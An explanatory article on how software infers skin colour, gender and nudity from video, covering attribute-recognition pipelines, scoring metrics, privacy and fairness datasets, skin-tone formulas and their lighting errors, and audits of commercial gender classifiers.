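# Detecting skin colour, gender and nudity in video, and when such inference harms privacy

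## What a video shows and what software can infer from it

Attribute inference is the use of software to assign a person attributes such as gender, skin tone, age band or state of undress. Computer scientists who work with footage of people walking call the task pedestrian attribute recognition. *UniPAR* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as identifying several attributes of a person at once, including gender, clothing and carried items. The paper lists its main uses as finding people in surveillance video and analysing customers in shops.

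Some attributes, such as wearing a blue jacket, are harmless in most settings. Others are sensitive, meaning that the law protects them or that people commonly want to control who knows them. Skin colour, gender and nudity are sensitive in this sense, even though anyone nearby can usually see them. Philosophers disagree about whether inferring a visible fact can violate privacy at all. Much of the wider argument about this software is also about what, if anything, the inference adds to what a passer-by already sees.

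### One clip, step by step

A camera on a lamp post might film a four-second clip of a person crossing a street. The pedestrian wears a backpack and dark, knee-length clothing, and looks down at a phone for the first half of the crossing. At 25 frames a second, the clip consists of 100 still images.

The software first runs a detector that draws a box around every person it finds in the frames. It then links the boxes that belong to the same person into a short sequence called a tracklet. The software can then discard everything outside the boxes.

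Next, a neural network turns each cropped image into features, a list of numbers that summarises the image. No single number in the list stands for "backpack". Training adjusts the network so that images that are alike in ways relevant to the task get similar lists. The system in *A Temporal Attentive Approach for Video-Based Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* (Chen, Li and Wang, 2019) takes six frames at a time, each 112 by 224 pixels, and reduces each frame to 2,048 numbers. For each attribute, it then merges the six lists into one by a weighted sum, using weights specific to that attribute. If a backpack is visible only in the last two frames, those frames can have large weights in the sum for "backpack" and small weights in the sum for "hair length".

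A classifier turns the merged list into a probability. In its simplest form it multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds up the results and squashes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot f + b)$$

Here $f$ is the list of features, $w$ the weights, $b$ a constant and $\sigma$ the squashing function. If the result for "female" is 0.93 and the cut-off is 0.5, the system writes "female" into its database, next to the time and the camera number. The weights come from examples that human annotators labelled, so the output is perceived gender, meaning the gender that someone would assign from appearance. This may differ from the pedestrian's own account of their gender.

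Some newer systems skip the box and process the whole picture. Fioresi, Dave and Shah (2025), in *Privacy Beyond Pixels*, feed 16 consecutive frames to a large pretrained network, which returns a single list of features for the clip. A small two-layer classifier then predicts seven attributes from these features, including skin colour, gender and partial nudity. Operators commonly store such features and reuse them for other tasks, such as recognising actions or searching an archive. A company may therefore hold information about people's gender that it never meant to record and that a small classifier can extract later.

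A passer-by who watched the same crossing would have noticed most of this and forgotten it within minutes. So far, the main difference is that the software keeps a searchable record.

### In plain view, from cues, and from behind the camera

How much software adds to what a video shows depends on how the footage reveals the attribute. *Towards a Visual Privacy Advisor* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2017) distinguishes three ways a photograph can reveal one. The attribute can be written in the image, as gender is on an identity card, it can be suggested by visual cues such as clothing or facial features, or it can require reasoning, as when an age gap suggests how two people are related. For video of people in public, it is more useful to divide cases by what a bystander could have seen, which also gives three.

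In the first case, the attribute is in plain view. The pedestrian crosses in daylight with bare arms, and the software records a skin tone. The recorded tone may be wrong, but if it is right, the operator learns nothing that people on the pavement did not already know.

When a pedestrian is 100 metres away with their back to the camera, software has only indirect cues to their gender. *When Gender is Hard to See* (Mbongo, Hambarde and Proença, 2025) uses drone and surveillance images taken from up to 120 metres away, where faces are blurred or missing. Its model infers gender from hairstyle, upper and lower clothing, footwear and bags. Each cue is weak alone, so the method relies on the combination. It also relies on convention, since high heels are evidence of gender only because of who usually wears them. The model is therefore more likely to mislabel someone who dresses against convention.

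Software can also infer gender from cues outside the body. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022), researchers covered up the people in photographs, left the background intact, and found that models still predicted gender better than chance. This was true even when they trained the models on one collection of images and tested them on another. Motion can also be used to identify people. In a test on recordings of 124 people walking, Fioresi and colleagues matched a clip to another clip of the same walker about 70% of the time, using features from a network not trained for this task.

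The third case concerns the person filming. Suppose the pedestrian is wearing camera glasses, and the footage shows the road, the traffic lights and occasionally a hand. In *EgoPrivacy*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested what models can infer about the wearer from such first-person video. One general model, with no special training, correctly identified the wearer's perceived gender in 73.15% of clips, compared with 90.96% on ordinary third-person video. A baseline that uses only how common each gender is in the data scores 60.74%. Hands appear to be the main clue, judging by which parts of the picture most influenced the predictions.

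That is a meaningful but limited gain of about 12 points over the baseline. For age, the best untrained model scored barely above the baseline (79.64% versus 79.48%), because most wearers were in the same age group.

Some of the evidence a model cites in this third case is weak. In *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked vision-language models (general models that take images or video with a written question and answer in text) to infer facts about the people who had made 508 everyday videos. For one clip, the model answered "female" partly because the camera moved slowly, at a low angle, over stone railings and reflections in water, a style it described as more common among women. A passer-by might well make the same guess from the same stereotype. The study's overall scores are a poor measure of how well models infer facts about unseen camera operators, because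 people appear in about 80% of the clips and the person who made the video may be one of them.

### What video adds to a photograph

The most obvious advantage of video over a still image is that it gives more views of the same person. Chen and colleagues give the example of a backpack that is hidden from the front but visible a second later, when the wearer has turned. Similarly, a bowed head can hide the length of someone's hair in one frame but not in the next. Motion also helps to distinguish clothes that look the same in a dim, low-resolution image, such as a dark skirt and dark shorts, because a skirt swings as the wearer moves. Video also captures attributes that a still can barely show, such as "running", which the survey *Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* (2019) lists among the advantages of video.

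The measured gains from video are smaller than these examples suggest. On one set of surveillance tracklets, Chen and colleagues reported gender accuracy of 91.32% from single images and 92.83% from video. For the colour of a person's top, the single-image method was slightly better. How a system combines frames matters more than having several of them, since another video network in the same comparison reached 86.49% for gender, well below the single-image result.

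The order of frames carries some information of its own. Zhang and colleagues found that one vision-language model identified gender with 89.92% accuracy from intact video, 88.89% from the same video with its frames shuffled, and 85.51% from single images. Shuffling lowered accuracy for marital status from 72.00% to 61.11%, which would fit a model that relies on how interactions unfold, but Zhang and colleagues mark only the differences for age and location as statistically significant. Li and colleagues found that classifiers able to use frame order beat one that ignored it. They also found that the benefit of extra frames levelled off at 8 to 16, so a handful of well-chosen stills would give an observer most of what the clip contains.

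The correct label can also change within a video, since someone's full face may be visible in one frame and gone in the next. For this reason, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) had annotators label every frame separately for *Privacy-Preserving Deep Action Recognition*. To get one answer per clip, they averaged their classifier's scores across frames, which worked better than taking the highest score.

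### How to score a classifier

Suppose an operator uses software to find every clip that shows a bare-chested person. Precision and recall measure how well the software does. Precision is the share of flagged clips that show a bare-chested person, and recall is the share of all such clips that the software flagged.

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

$TP$ counts correct flags, $FP$ false alarms and $FN$ misses. Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can hide large differences in performance. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) illustrates this with 20 cases. When 10 are positive, the classifier flags 10 and gets 6 right, for a precision of 0.6. When only 5 are positive, it flags 9 and gets 3 right, for a precision of 0.33. Accuracy and recall are 0.6 both times. In Chen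 and colleagues' results, moving from images to video barely changed accuracy for hats (96.91% to 97.51%), while F1, a score that combines precision and recall, rose from 57.57% to 77.84%.

Both measures depend on the cut-off. A strict one gives few false alarms and many misses, a lax one the reverse. Average precision avoids the choice by ranking all the clips by score and moving the cut-off down the list. Here are five clips, of which three show a bare chest:

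| Rank | Score | Bare chest? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | no | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | yes | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 0.4 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/3 |
| 5 | 0.2 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/3 |

Average precision is the mean of the precision values at the rows marked "yes", which here is (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.75) / 3, or 0.81. This is a standard way of computing the area under the precision-recall curve, which is the formal definition of average precision. Class-based mean average precision, or cMAP, which Orekondy and colleagues used for privacy attributes, is the mean of the average precisions for all the attributes. If the average precision for a second attribute were 0.50, the cMAP would be 0.65, usually written as 65%. A higher cMAP means the attributes are easier to detect.

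A classifier that gives every clip a random score has an average precision equal to the share of clips that carry the label, as Saito and Rehmsmeier show. The clips at the top of its ranking are a random sample, so wherever the cut-off falls, about the same share of them carry the label as in the whole collection. If 80 clips in 100 carry one label and 30 carry another, random scores give average precisions of about 0.80 and 0.30, so the cMAP expected by chance is about 55% rather than 0%.

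Real test sets behave this way. Fioresi and colleagues report a chance level of 58.3% on one collection of labelled action videos and 58.7% on another. Their classifiers reached 76.4% and 75.9% on the unaltered footage. The 76.4% score covers only about 43% of the distance between chance and a perfect score. If a method for removing attributes from video lowers the cMAP to 58%, it has left that classifier nothing to use.

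Wu and colleagues' annotators recorded the gender of the people in a frame as male, female, both, or impossible to tell. For testing, the researchers merged these labels into "can tell" and "cannot tell". A high score for gender on that test therefore means that the classifier recognises footage in which gender is discernible, not that it identifies the gender correctly. The collections that Fioresi and colleagues scored follow the same present-or-absent scheme.

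Such scores may not hold for cameras other than those that produced the test footage. Xu and colleagues write that the best pedestrian models' performance "drops sharply" in unfamiliar scenes, where cameras and lighting differ from those in training.

### Declining to answer

A classifier with only two possible outputs has to pick one even when a figure is too distant to make out, and the database then holds a guess that looks like any other entry. The remedy is abstention, which means allowing the system to answer "unknown". Mbongo and colleagues add this as a third class beside male and female, so that the classifier need not choose between the two when an image is poor. With a vision-language model, the written question can include an instruction that allows the answer "unknown". The abstention rate is the share of cases in which the model gives that answer.

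Accuracy figures mean little without the abstention rate. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, the Alibaba model qwen2.5-vl-72b got gender right in 88.27% of the cases it answered, against 67.07% for human volunteers. Zhang and colleagues call such results superhuman. But the model abstained on 56.54% of clips, while the volunteers never answered "unknown" for gender, though they could have. The model therefore named the right gender in about 38% of all clips. If it had tossed a coin for the rest, it would have been right about 67% of the time, the same as the volunteers.

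## Datasets: how skin colour, gender and nudity become labels

Researchers score a classifier by comparing its output with labels that people wrote beforehand, and they usually train it on labels of the same kind. Whoever writes the labels therefore decides what the software will classify as nudity. For example, a man jogging past a camera in a T-shirt and shorts is dressed under the definitions in VISPR, a collection of photographs, but partly nude under those in PA-HMDB51, a collection of video clips that researchers use together with VISPR.

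Researchers built both collections to study privacy, using footage already online or in older datasets. Meta and Sony made datasets of paid, consenting participants to test whether software works equally well for everyone. The two groups of datasets differ in who supplies the labels, and therefore in the errors a test can reveal.

### VISPR: a checklist of private facts

Orekondy and colleagues built VISPR to train software that warns people before they share a photograph that reveals private information. They found no standard list of such information, so they compiled one. They took items from the European Union's 1995 data protection directive and the US Privacy Act of 1974, and added others from the rules against sharing personal information on sites such as Twitter, Reddit and Flickr. Then they looked through photographs on those sites for anything they had missed, which gave them a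 list of 104 attributes.

The team downloaded 100,000 random photographs from OpenImages, a collection of about nine million Flickr pictures, and annotators labelled 10,000 of them. Many attributes hardly ever appeared, so the team searched OpenImages for more examples, and then searched Flickr by hand for the 37 attributes that still had fewer than 40 images. They dropped 19 attributes that were too hard to find or that the images did not show clearly. They then merged similar attributes, such as home and work phone numbers, which reduced the remaining 85 to 68. The finished dataset has 22,167 images with about five labels each. The most common attribute appears in 10,460 images and the rarest in 44.

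In the first pass, three annotators each labelled a separate set of images, so nobody can calculate how often they would have disagreed. The team later rechecked attributes that had fewer than 500 images or that users considered sensitive. They also discarded every image an annotator was unsure about, which probably makes the collection easier to classify than ordinary footage.

For most attributes, a VISPR label records only that the information is visible. "Gender" applies when cues such as clothing, hair or coloured nails make someone's gender clear, so photographs of a woman and of a man get the same label. "Skin colour" applies when an annotator can place the person as white, brown or black, but the label does not record which. The nudity labels do describe the person, because "partial nudity" means that someone appears in underwear and "complete nudity" means that someone appears without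 clothes.

### PA-HMDB51: five attributes, frame by frame

VISPR has no video and no action labels. Wu and colleagues needed both because they wanted to remove sensitive attributes from video while keeping the actions recognisable. In earlier work they had measured privacy on VISPR and action recognition on a different dataset, an approach they came to regard as unconvincing. For PA-HMDB51, they added privacy labels to 515 clips from HMDB51, a collection of videos of 51 human actions. The labels cover the five VISPR attributes they considered most relevant to cameras in the home.

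Students at Texas A&M University labelled every frame. At least three people annotated each video and the team then cross-checked the results. These were the options:

| Attribute | Possible labels |
|---|---|
| Skin colour | unidentifiable; white; brown/yellow; black; coexisting (people with different skin colours) |
| Gender | unidentifiable; male; female; coexisting |
| Nudity | none (long sleeves and trousers); partial (short sleeves, skirt or shorts); semi-nudity (half-naked body) |
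| Face | invisible (under 10% visible); partially visible (10–70%); completely visible (over 70%) |
| Relationship | unidentifiable; identifiable |

Some of these choices are odd. A single group, "brown/yellow", covers everyone between white and black. Nudity has no "unidentifiable" option, although a close-up of a face doesn't show whether the person is clothed. It also has no separate label for full nudity.

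The labels also describe frames rather than people. If a frame shows several people, its nudity label is based on the most exposed person, so one bare-chested man at a barbecue is enough for the whole frame to be labelled semi-nude. If the same frame is marked "coexisting" for gender, the labels do not record whether the bare chest belongs to a man or a woman.

Wu and colleagues considered PA-HMDB51's 515 clips too few to train on, so they trained their classifiers on VISPR, which defines nudity differently, and used PA-HMDB51 only for testing. In a related test, they told human volunteers to count shorts and skirts as semi-nudity, along with bare chests. A classifier that had learned VISPR's definition perfectly would not label the jogger in shorts as semi-nude, which would be an error under that guideline. Some of the errors measured on PA-HMDB51 may therefore come from the two sets of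 annotators defining nudity differently.

### The choice of clips

People rarely publish footage of themselves half-dressed, so semi-nudity is uncommon in public video datasets. When building PA-HMDB51, Wu and colleagues deliberately chose clips that show it. Many hair-brushing videos do, and the dataset contains 25 of them, compared with an average of about ten clips per action. The labels remained unbalanced even after this selection.

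Oversampling semi-nude clips is a sensible way to get enough examples, but it raises a detector's measured precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Suppose a detector catches 90% of semi-nude clips and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 30 clips in 100 are semi-nude, about 79% of its flags are correct. If only 3 in 100 are semi-nude, about 22% of the same detector's flags are correct. Precision measured on an oversampled dataset is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a camera in a living room would produce.

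The selection can also tie an attribute to an action. Wu and colleagues measured such links by calculating the share of each action's frames that carry each label, such as the share of kissing frames that show an identifiable relationship. If people in hair-brushing clips are often semi-nude, a classifier can predict nudity more accurately by recognising a hairbrush. They also expected a strong link between brushing hair and gender, because women do it more often in such footage. Such a link makes it harder to hide the attribute without also hiding the action.

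### VP-HMDB51 and VP-UCF101: one answer per video

In *STPrivacy*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) labelled all 6,849 videos in HMDB51 and all 13,320 in UCF101 to have enough for training as well as testing. UCF101 is a collection of YouTube videos showing 101 actions, many of them sports. The labelled versions, VP-HMDB51 and VP-UCF101, keep the original division into training and test videos, so a classifier can learn from labels that follow the same definitions as the test labels.

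The team kept the five attributes but simplified the labels. More than three annotators watched each video and independently answered yes or no for each attribute, and the majority answer became the label. They judged whether the attribute was identifiable "throughout the entire video", which leaves some room for interpretation when, for example, a gymnast faces the camera for half of a clip and turns away for the rest. Because they gave one answer per clip, the labels don't record such changes, as frame-by-frame labels would.

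This gives about 100,000 labels, none of which records anyone's actual gender or skin colour. For example, a label in VP-UCF101 can indicate that gender is identifiable in a video of a basketball game, but not whether men or women are playing.

### "Can tell" and "cannot tell"

PA-HMDB51 records which gender and skin colour the annotators saw, but the standard test doesn't use this information. Wu and colleagues reduced every attribute, including gender, to two options because they had trained their classifiers on VISPR, where most labels record only whether an attribute is visible.

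A high score for skin colour or gender therefore shows only that the attribute is readable. It is no evidence that a shop's camera would record the right value.

The test also measures leakage indirectly. Someone misusing anonymized footage would presumably want to know whether a particular person is a man or a woman, but the "can tell" test includes no classifier trained to answer that. Nudity is again an exception, since a positive label means that someone in the footage is at least partly undressed.

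People find the simplified question easy when the footage is clear. Wu and colleagues had 40 volunteers label 30 unaltered clips. The volunteers' labels matched the reference labels with F1 scores of 0.99 for skin colour, gender and nudity, and 0.92 for relationship. This suggests that annotators rarely disagree about whether someone's skin colour is visible, though agreement about which colour it is could be much lower.

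### Datasets made with consent

VISPR's photographs came mostly from Flickr and UCF101's videos from YouTube, rather than from people who had agreed to let researchers label their bodies. Datasets of people are often collected this way. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) compared their dataset with 27 others showing people and found that only four mentioned consent.

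The main reason to collect such labels with consent has been fairness testing, though critics dispute whether that purpose justifies labelling people at all. To find out whether software fails more often for people with dark skin, a tester needs footage labelled by skin tone. In *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI*, Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues (2021) tested the five winning entries in a competition to detect deepfakes, which are videos that software has convincingly altered. All five were poor at identifying fakes that showed people with darker skin.

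That test used Casual Conversations, a dataset in which paid actors talk to the camera for about a minute at a time. Meta created the dataset and later released a second version, which Porgali, Albiero and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset*. Xiang and colleagues' dataset, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), comes from Sony and consists of photographs rather than video.

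| | Casual Conversations v1 | Casual Conversations v2 | FHIBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 45,186 videos, 3,011 people | 26,467 videos, 5,567 people | 10,318 photographs, 1,981 people |
| Places | five US cities | seven countries | 81 countries and areas |
| Gender | self-reported: male, female or other | self-reported, with options such as "transgender man" | self-reported pronouns |
| Skin tone | annotators, Fitzpatrick scale | annotators, Fitzpatrick and Monk scales | self-reported, Fitzpatrick tones |
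| Training AI on it | not with the labels | not with labels such as age and gender | only for methods that detect or reduce bias |

Participants in the second version of Casual Conversations could leave any question about themselves blank. They can withdraw their data at any time by writing to the email address on Meta's *Casual Conversations v2 dataset* page.

Sony's arrangements for withdrawal are more detailed. According to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), Sony promises to process a withdrawal within 30 days. It then publishes a new version of the dataset without the person's images and emails every user, telling them to delete the old one. The participant keeps the payment. Withdrawal cannot undo papers or software that others have already produced from the images, as the consent form told participants.

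FHIBE's terms also forbid users to infer the subjects' gender, race or ethnicity, or to use the photographs to evaluate biometric categorisation tools. Xiang and colleagues used the photographs to test how often a general model gets people's gender wrong, so the terms presumably allow bias tests of that sort. But a company could not use FHIBE to check a product that sorts shoppers by gender, even to find out whether the product works worse for some of them.

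Collecting images with consent is expensive. Sony paid almost $308,500 for the images in FHIBE and about $450,000 more for quality checks, legal work and a data platform, not counting the time of 25 staff. Datasets of willing participants also tend to look tidier than real footage. Xiang and colleagues note that the people in the second Casual Conversations face the camera, mostly indoors, unlike a pedestrian seen from behind. About half of its videos come from Asia and most of the rest from Latin America, with none from Africa or Europe, whereas 45% of FHIBE's images come from Africa.

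None of the three datasets has labels for nudity, and Sony's reviewers removed any image that contained it. Testing whether a nudity detector flags dark-skinned people more often than light-skinned people requires other data.

### Skin-tone scales and how far annotators agree

The Fitzpatrick scale, from dermatology, sorts skin into six types by how it reacts to ultraviolet light, from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which is very dark and never burns. A video does not show whether someone burns in the sun, so annotators have to judge the type from the colour they see.

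The scale is also skewed towards lighter skin. According to Hazirbas and colleagues, three of its six types cover white skin, two cover brown and only one covers black. They used it anyway because it was in common use. Researchers often pair the types into light, medium and dark groups, which evens out the numbers. But by Hazirbas and colleagues' description, the medium group then mixes some white and some brown skin, and the dark group still does not distinguish between shades of black skin.

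The Monk scale, named after the sociologist Ellis Monk, has ten tones. Porgali and colleagues had annotators label the same participants on both the Monk and Fitzpatrick scales. The two sets of labels were somewhat correlated, and the Monk labels were more spread out. In a sample record the team published, a participant from Mexico is labelled Fitzpatrick type III and Monk tone 5, with medium confidence for both.

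A finer skin-tone scale is useful if the extra distinctions are real. A tester could then notice that a face detector works for medium-brown skin but fails for the darkest tones, which a single "dark" group would hide. But a finer scale also gives annotators more chances to choose different, neighbouring tones for the same person. Porgali and colleagues report that annotators had medium or high confidence in more than 90% of labels on either scale, but two confident annotators can still choose different tones.

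Lighting makes skin type harder to label, because the same face looks darker in a dim room. For the first Casual Conversations dataset, Hazirbas and colleagues reduced this problem by showing annotators frames from several videos of each person. Eight annotators then voted on the Fitzpatrick type, and a vote counted half if the annotator was unsure. Suppose four choose type IV but three of them are unsure, three confidently choose type III, and one confidently chooses type V. Type IV gets 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 points and type III gets 3, so the person is recorded as type III although more annotators chose type IV. The published label is a single type, so users of the dataset can't tell from it whether the vote was close or unanimous.

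Xiang and colleagues measured annotator agreement for FHIBE across visible attributes, not for skin tone alone. Each data supplier labelled the same 70 images three times, using different annotators. Agreement was above 80% within a supplier and 70% between suppliers. It was above 90% for outlines and body positions, so the team describes the attribute labels as noisier. If separate teams of annotators agree on only 70% of labels, a classifier that matches one team's labels 75% of the time may be doing about as well as possible.

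FHIBE avoids part of the problem because the people photographed reported both their natural skin tone and how it appeared in each image. Quality checkers who disagreed about the apparent tone could add their own label but not overwrite the original, and Sony publishes both.

Self-reports are still not the right choice for every purpose. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) treats skin tone as a subjective attribute, unlike age or gender identity, and notes that both versions of Casual Conversations have annotators label it. Many projects have used dermatologists, who know the Fitzpatrick scale well, but using them is impractical for large datasets.

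### Who decides someone's gender

In *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), Os Keyes reviewed how papers on automatic gender recognition defined gender. Nearly all treated it as binary, and most also treated it as unchanging and readable from the body. Keyes concluded that the field consistently defined gender in a way that excluded transgender people, who would therefore face a disproportionate share of the risk if such systems were used.

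PA-HMDB51 follows the two-value pattern because annotators who can identify a person's gender must label it male or female. VISPR's definition of gender relies partly on conventions, such as coloured nails, rather than anatomy, but it still assumes that a stranger can tell a person's gender.

The datasets made with consent depart from the pattern to different degrees. Hazirbas and colleagues recorded each person's gender at the time of filming, which allows for change, but the only options besides a blank were "male", "female" and "other", which they acknowledged was too simple. For FHIBE, Xiang and colleagues asked for pronouns, with six options, because people usually share their pronouns publicly, whereas gender identity and sex can be sensitive, especially for minorities. This protects participants, but pronouns measure gender less directly, so some precision is lost.

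Whether a classifier's output counts as an error depends on where the label came from. If annotators label a transgender man as a woman and a classifier outputs "female", the output is correct by the annotators' label but misgenders him by his own account. A study of misgendering therefore needs self-reports. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* recommends self-reports for studying how a model treats people's identities, and annotators' labels for studying how it performs on perceived attributes across many kinds of images.

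Self-reports can be false, however. FHIBE's suppliers paid more for people from hard-to-recruit groups, which gave fraudsters a reason to submit photographs of strangers. Sony removed 3,848 suspicious images, then checked a random sample of 400 of the remaining people and found photographs of 14 of them online. It removed those 14 and estimated from the sample that about 3.5% of the remaining subjects were suspicious. It could not verify what the others said about themselves.

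Some groups in these datasets are also too small to measure error rates reliably. In the first Casual Conversations, only 0.1% of the 3,011 participants, or about three people, chose "other" as their gender, so one mistake would raise a classifier's error rate for that group by about 33 percentage points. Most participants in the second version described themselves as cisgender men or women. FHIBE has 1,234 combinations of age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, and half of them contain nine images or fewer.

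## Detecting skin colour and gender: methods and test results

Software can compute a skin tone from the pixels of a face with a simple formula. Nobody has such a formula for gender, so gender classifiers learn from labelled examples. Skin-tone software therefore tends to fail when the light is unusual, while gender classifiers tend to fail when a person looks unlike the examples.

### From skin pixels to an angle

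The software first has to select which pixels to measure. *True to Tone?* (Schneider, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of doing this, in order to give computer-generated characters the skin colour of people in photographs. The simpler method finds the face and measures a square 15% as wide as the face on each cheek, because cheeks are fairly even in colour. The other sorts the pixels of the whole face into five groups of similar colour and averages the three brightest groups, which reduces the effect of shadows.

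The software then converts the average colour from red, green and blue values to CIELAB, a colour space that matches human vision more closely. CIELAB describes a colour with three numbers: $L^*$ is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, $a^*$ runs from green to red, and $b^*$ runs from blue to yellow. The individual typology angle, a measure from cosmetics research and dermatology, uses two of them:

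$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\left(\frac{L^* - 50}{b^*}\right) \times \frac{180}{\pi}$$

Suppose the cheeks in one frame average 200 for red, 160 for green and 140 for blue, on a scale from 0 to 255. The standard conversion gives $L^* = 69$, $a^* = 12$ and $b^* = 16$. The fraction is 19/16, or about 1.19, and the angle whose tangent is 1.19 is about 50°. Lighter skin gives a larger angle. The last step is to look the angle up in a table of categories, usually these six:

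| Angle | Category |
|---|---|
| above 55° | very light |
| 41° to 55° | light |
| 28° to 41° | intermediate |
| 10° to 28° | tan |
| −30° to 10° | brown |
| below −30° | dark |

The face in the example falls in the "light" category. Other tables use different category boundaries. *Estimating Skin Tone and Effects on Classification Performance in Dermatology Datasets* (2019), for instance, puts angles from 48° to 55° in a separate category.

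The formula ignores $a^*$, so a pale face and a sunburnt one can get the same angle if they differ only in redness. According to *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023), the angle uses $L^*$ and $b^*$ because they best explain how skin changes as it tans. The paper proposes also reporting a hue angle, $\arctan(b^*/a^*)$, which would be about 53° here and lower for a redder face.

### Lighting, camera settings and compression

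A camera records the light that skin reflects, which depends on both the skin and the light falling on it, and the formula cannot separate the two. Stepping into a doorway can easily halve the light on a face. If this happens to the face in the example and the camera settings stay the same, $L^*$ drops to about 51 and $b^*$ to about 13. The angle then falls from 50° to about 6°, which moves the same person three categories darker, to "brown".

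Automatic exposure corrects some of this, but the camera usually sets it for the whole scene, so someone standing in front of a bright window still comes out dark. The camera's colour balance also affects the angle. A warm lamp that raises $b^*$ from 16 to 24 lowers the angle to 38°, or "intermediate". Strongly bluish light can push $b^*$ below zero, which makes the formula give a wrong result. With $L^* = 69$ and $b^* = -2$, it gives −84°, which classifies a light-skinned face as "dark".

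*Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification* (2023) reports this problem in close-up photographs of skin and calculates the angle with two versions of the arctangent. The alternative version would give the bluish face an angle of 96°, or "very light", which is also wrong. According to the paper, angles from different studies are comparable only if researchers know the lighting and device and correct for both.

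Compression mostly affects small faces and hardly matters on a face 200 pixels wide. Common video formats store colour at half the resolution of brightness in each direction, so four neighbouring pixels share one colour. On a face 20 pixels wide, a cheek square is 3 pixels wide and its $b^*$ is calculated from only four stored colour values, which heavy compression rounds.

Averaging over frames reduces errors that change at random from frame to frame, such as sensor noise and some compression errors. If the errors are independent, averaging 16 frames cuts them to a quarter. Averaging doesn't correct the tint from a lamp that affects every frame, and it can produce a value that fits none of the frames. If someone's skin measures 50° in sunlight for half the clip and 6° in shade for the other half, the average is 28°, on the border between "tan" and "intermediate". Discarding badly lit frames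 first would usually help more than averaging more frames.

Another remedy is to estimate the lighting from the whole picture and remove its effect before measuring the skin. Schneider and colleagues tested both of their sampling methods with and without such a correction, using 19,848 faces rendered from 827 photographs. Colour errors were consistently larger for darker skin. Some of that error comes from the graphics software that drew the faces, so the results don't only reflect how well the methods analysed the photographs. But they are consistent with a known tendency of these methods to mistake dark skin for lighter skin in poor light.

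### How accurate skin-tone classifiers are

Newer systems replace the formula with a neural network trained on labelled faces. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) compared both approaches on 42,313 photographs of 3,564 people, labelled on the ten-tone Monk scale. Their own network, SkinToneNet, takes the whole photograph as input. They also tested the systems on FACET, a separate collection of photographs with Monk labels.

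| System | Exact tone | Within one tone | Exact tone, FACET | Within one tone, FACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 10% | 28% | 10% | 28% |
| stone, an existing colour-based tool | 12% | 28% | 6% | 22% |
| Colour statistics with a simple classifier | 34% | 72% | 18% | 49% |
| SkinToneNet | 43% | 87% | 27% | 70% |

With an exact score of 43%, SkinToneNet agreed with the labels about as well as the human annotators agreed with each other. One annotator labelled the whole collection, and two others relabelled 1,000 of the people in it. The annotators chose exactly the same tone 38.8% of the time and came within one tone 88% of the time. A single Monk tone in an operator's database is therefore weak evidence, but a coarse division into light, medium and dark skin should be fairly reliable in good light. Harsh shadows, overexposure and strongly coloured light caused large errors.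 Matias and colleagues write that someone with the darkest Monk tone can look like tone 3 under intense light.

Some published scores are much higher, and Matias and colleagues show one possible reason. In their collection, all photographs of the same person have the same label, so a network can score well by recognising faces if photographs of one person are in both the training set and the test set. With the data split this way, SkinToneNet reached 90.5% for the exact tone, averaged over the ten tones, compared with 35.6% on people who were not in the training set.

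SkinToneNet performed better with the whole photograph than with the skin alone, probably because the surroundings help it estimate the lighting. However, most of the people with the four darkest tones came from one collection of African faces, so the network might learn to recognise that collection's cameras or backgrounds instead of skin tone. Matias and colleagues mapped which parts of a picture most influenced the output and found mainly the face and nearby skin, which makes this less likely. The drop on FACET could also have occurred because FACET's annotators used the scale differently.

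All of these results are for single images. Matias and colleagues name video as future work, so the accuracy of skin-tone labels in video must still largely be extrapolated from these results.

### Gender from faces: Gender Shades and its successors

In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, a test of commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classifies gender from faces. They used portraits of members of parliament, grouped by sex and skin type. MIT News reported error rates for darker-skinned women above 20% for one product and above 34% for the other two, while no product exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The table shows the highest rates among the three products, as given by Gendered Innovations, a Stanford University project. It also shows rates for Amazon's Rekognition from a 2019 follow-up, which Inquirer Technology's *Researchers say Amazon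 face-detection technology shows bias* describes.

| | Gender Shades, highest error | Amazon Rekognition, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 35% | 31% |
| Darker-skinned men | 12% | 1% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 7% | 7% |
| Lighter-skinned men | under 1% | 0% |

The three companies in the first test released new versions within seven months. By the time of the follow-up, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5%, according to VentureBeat. Amazon disputed the result for its own software and said its tests of an updated version showed no difference in accuracy between ethnicities.

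Soon afterwards, *Saving Face* (2020) tested both companies' systems on photographs of celebrities. Microsoft got gender right 99.94% of the time and Amazon 99.75%. For age, which the earlier audits had not covered, they scored 74.09% and 58.40%. Age is a harder task, so the comparison is loose, but the gap would be consistent with companies fixing mainly what outsiders had tested.

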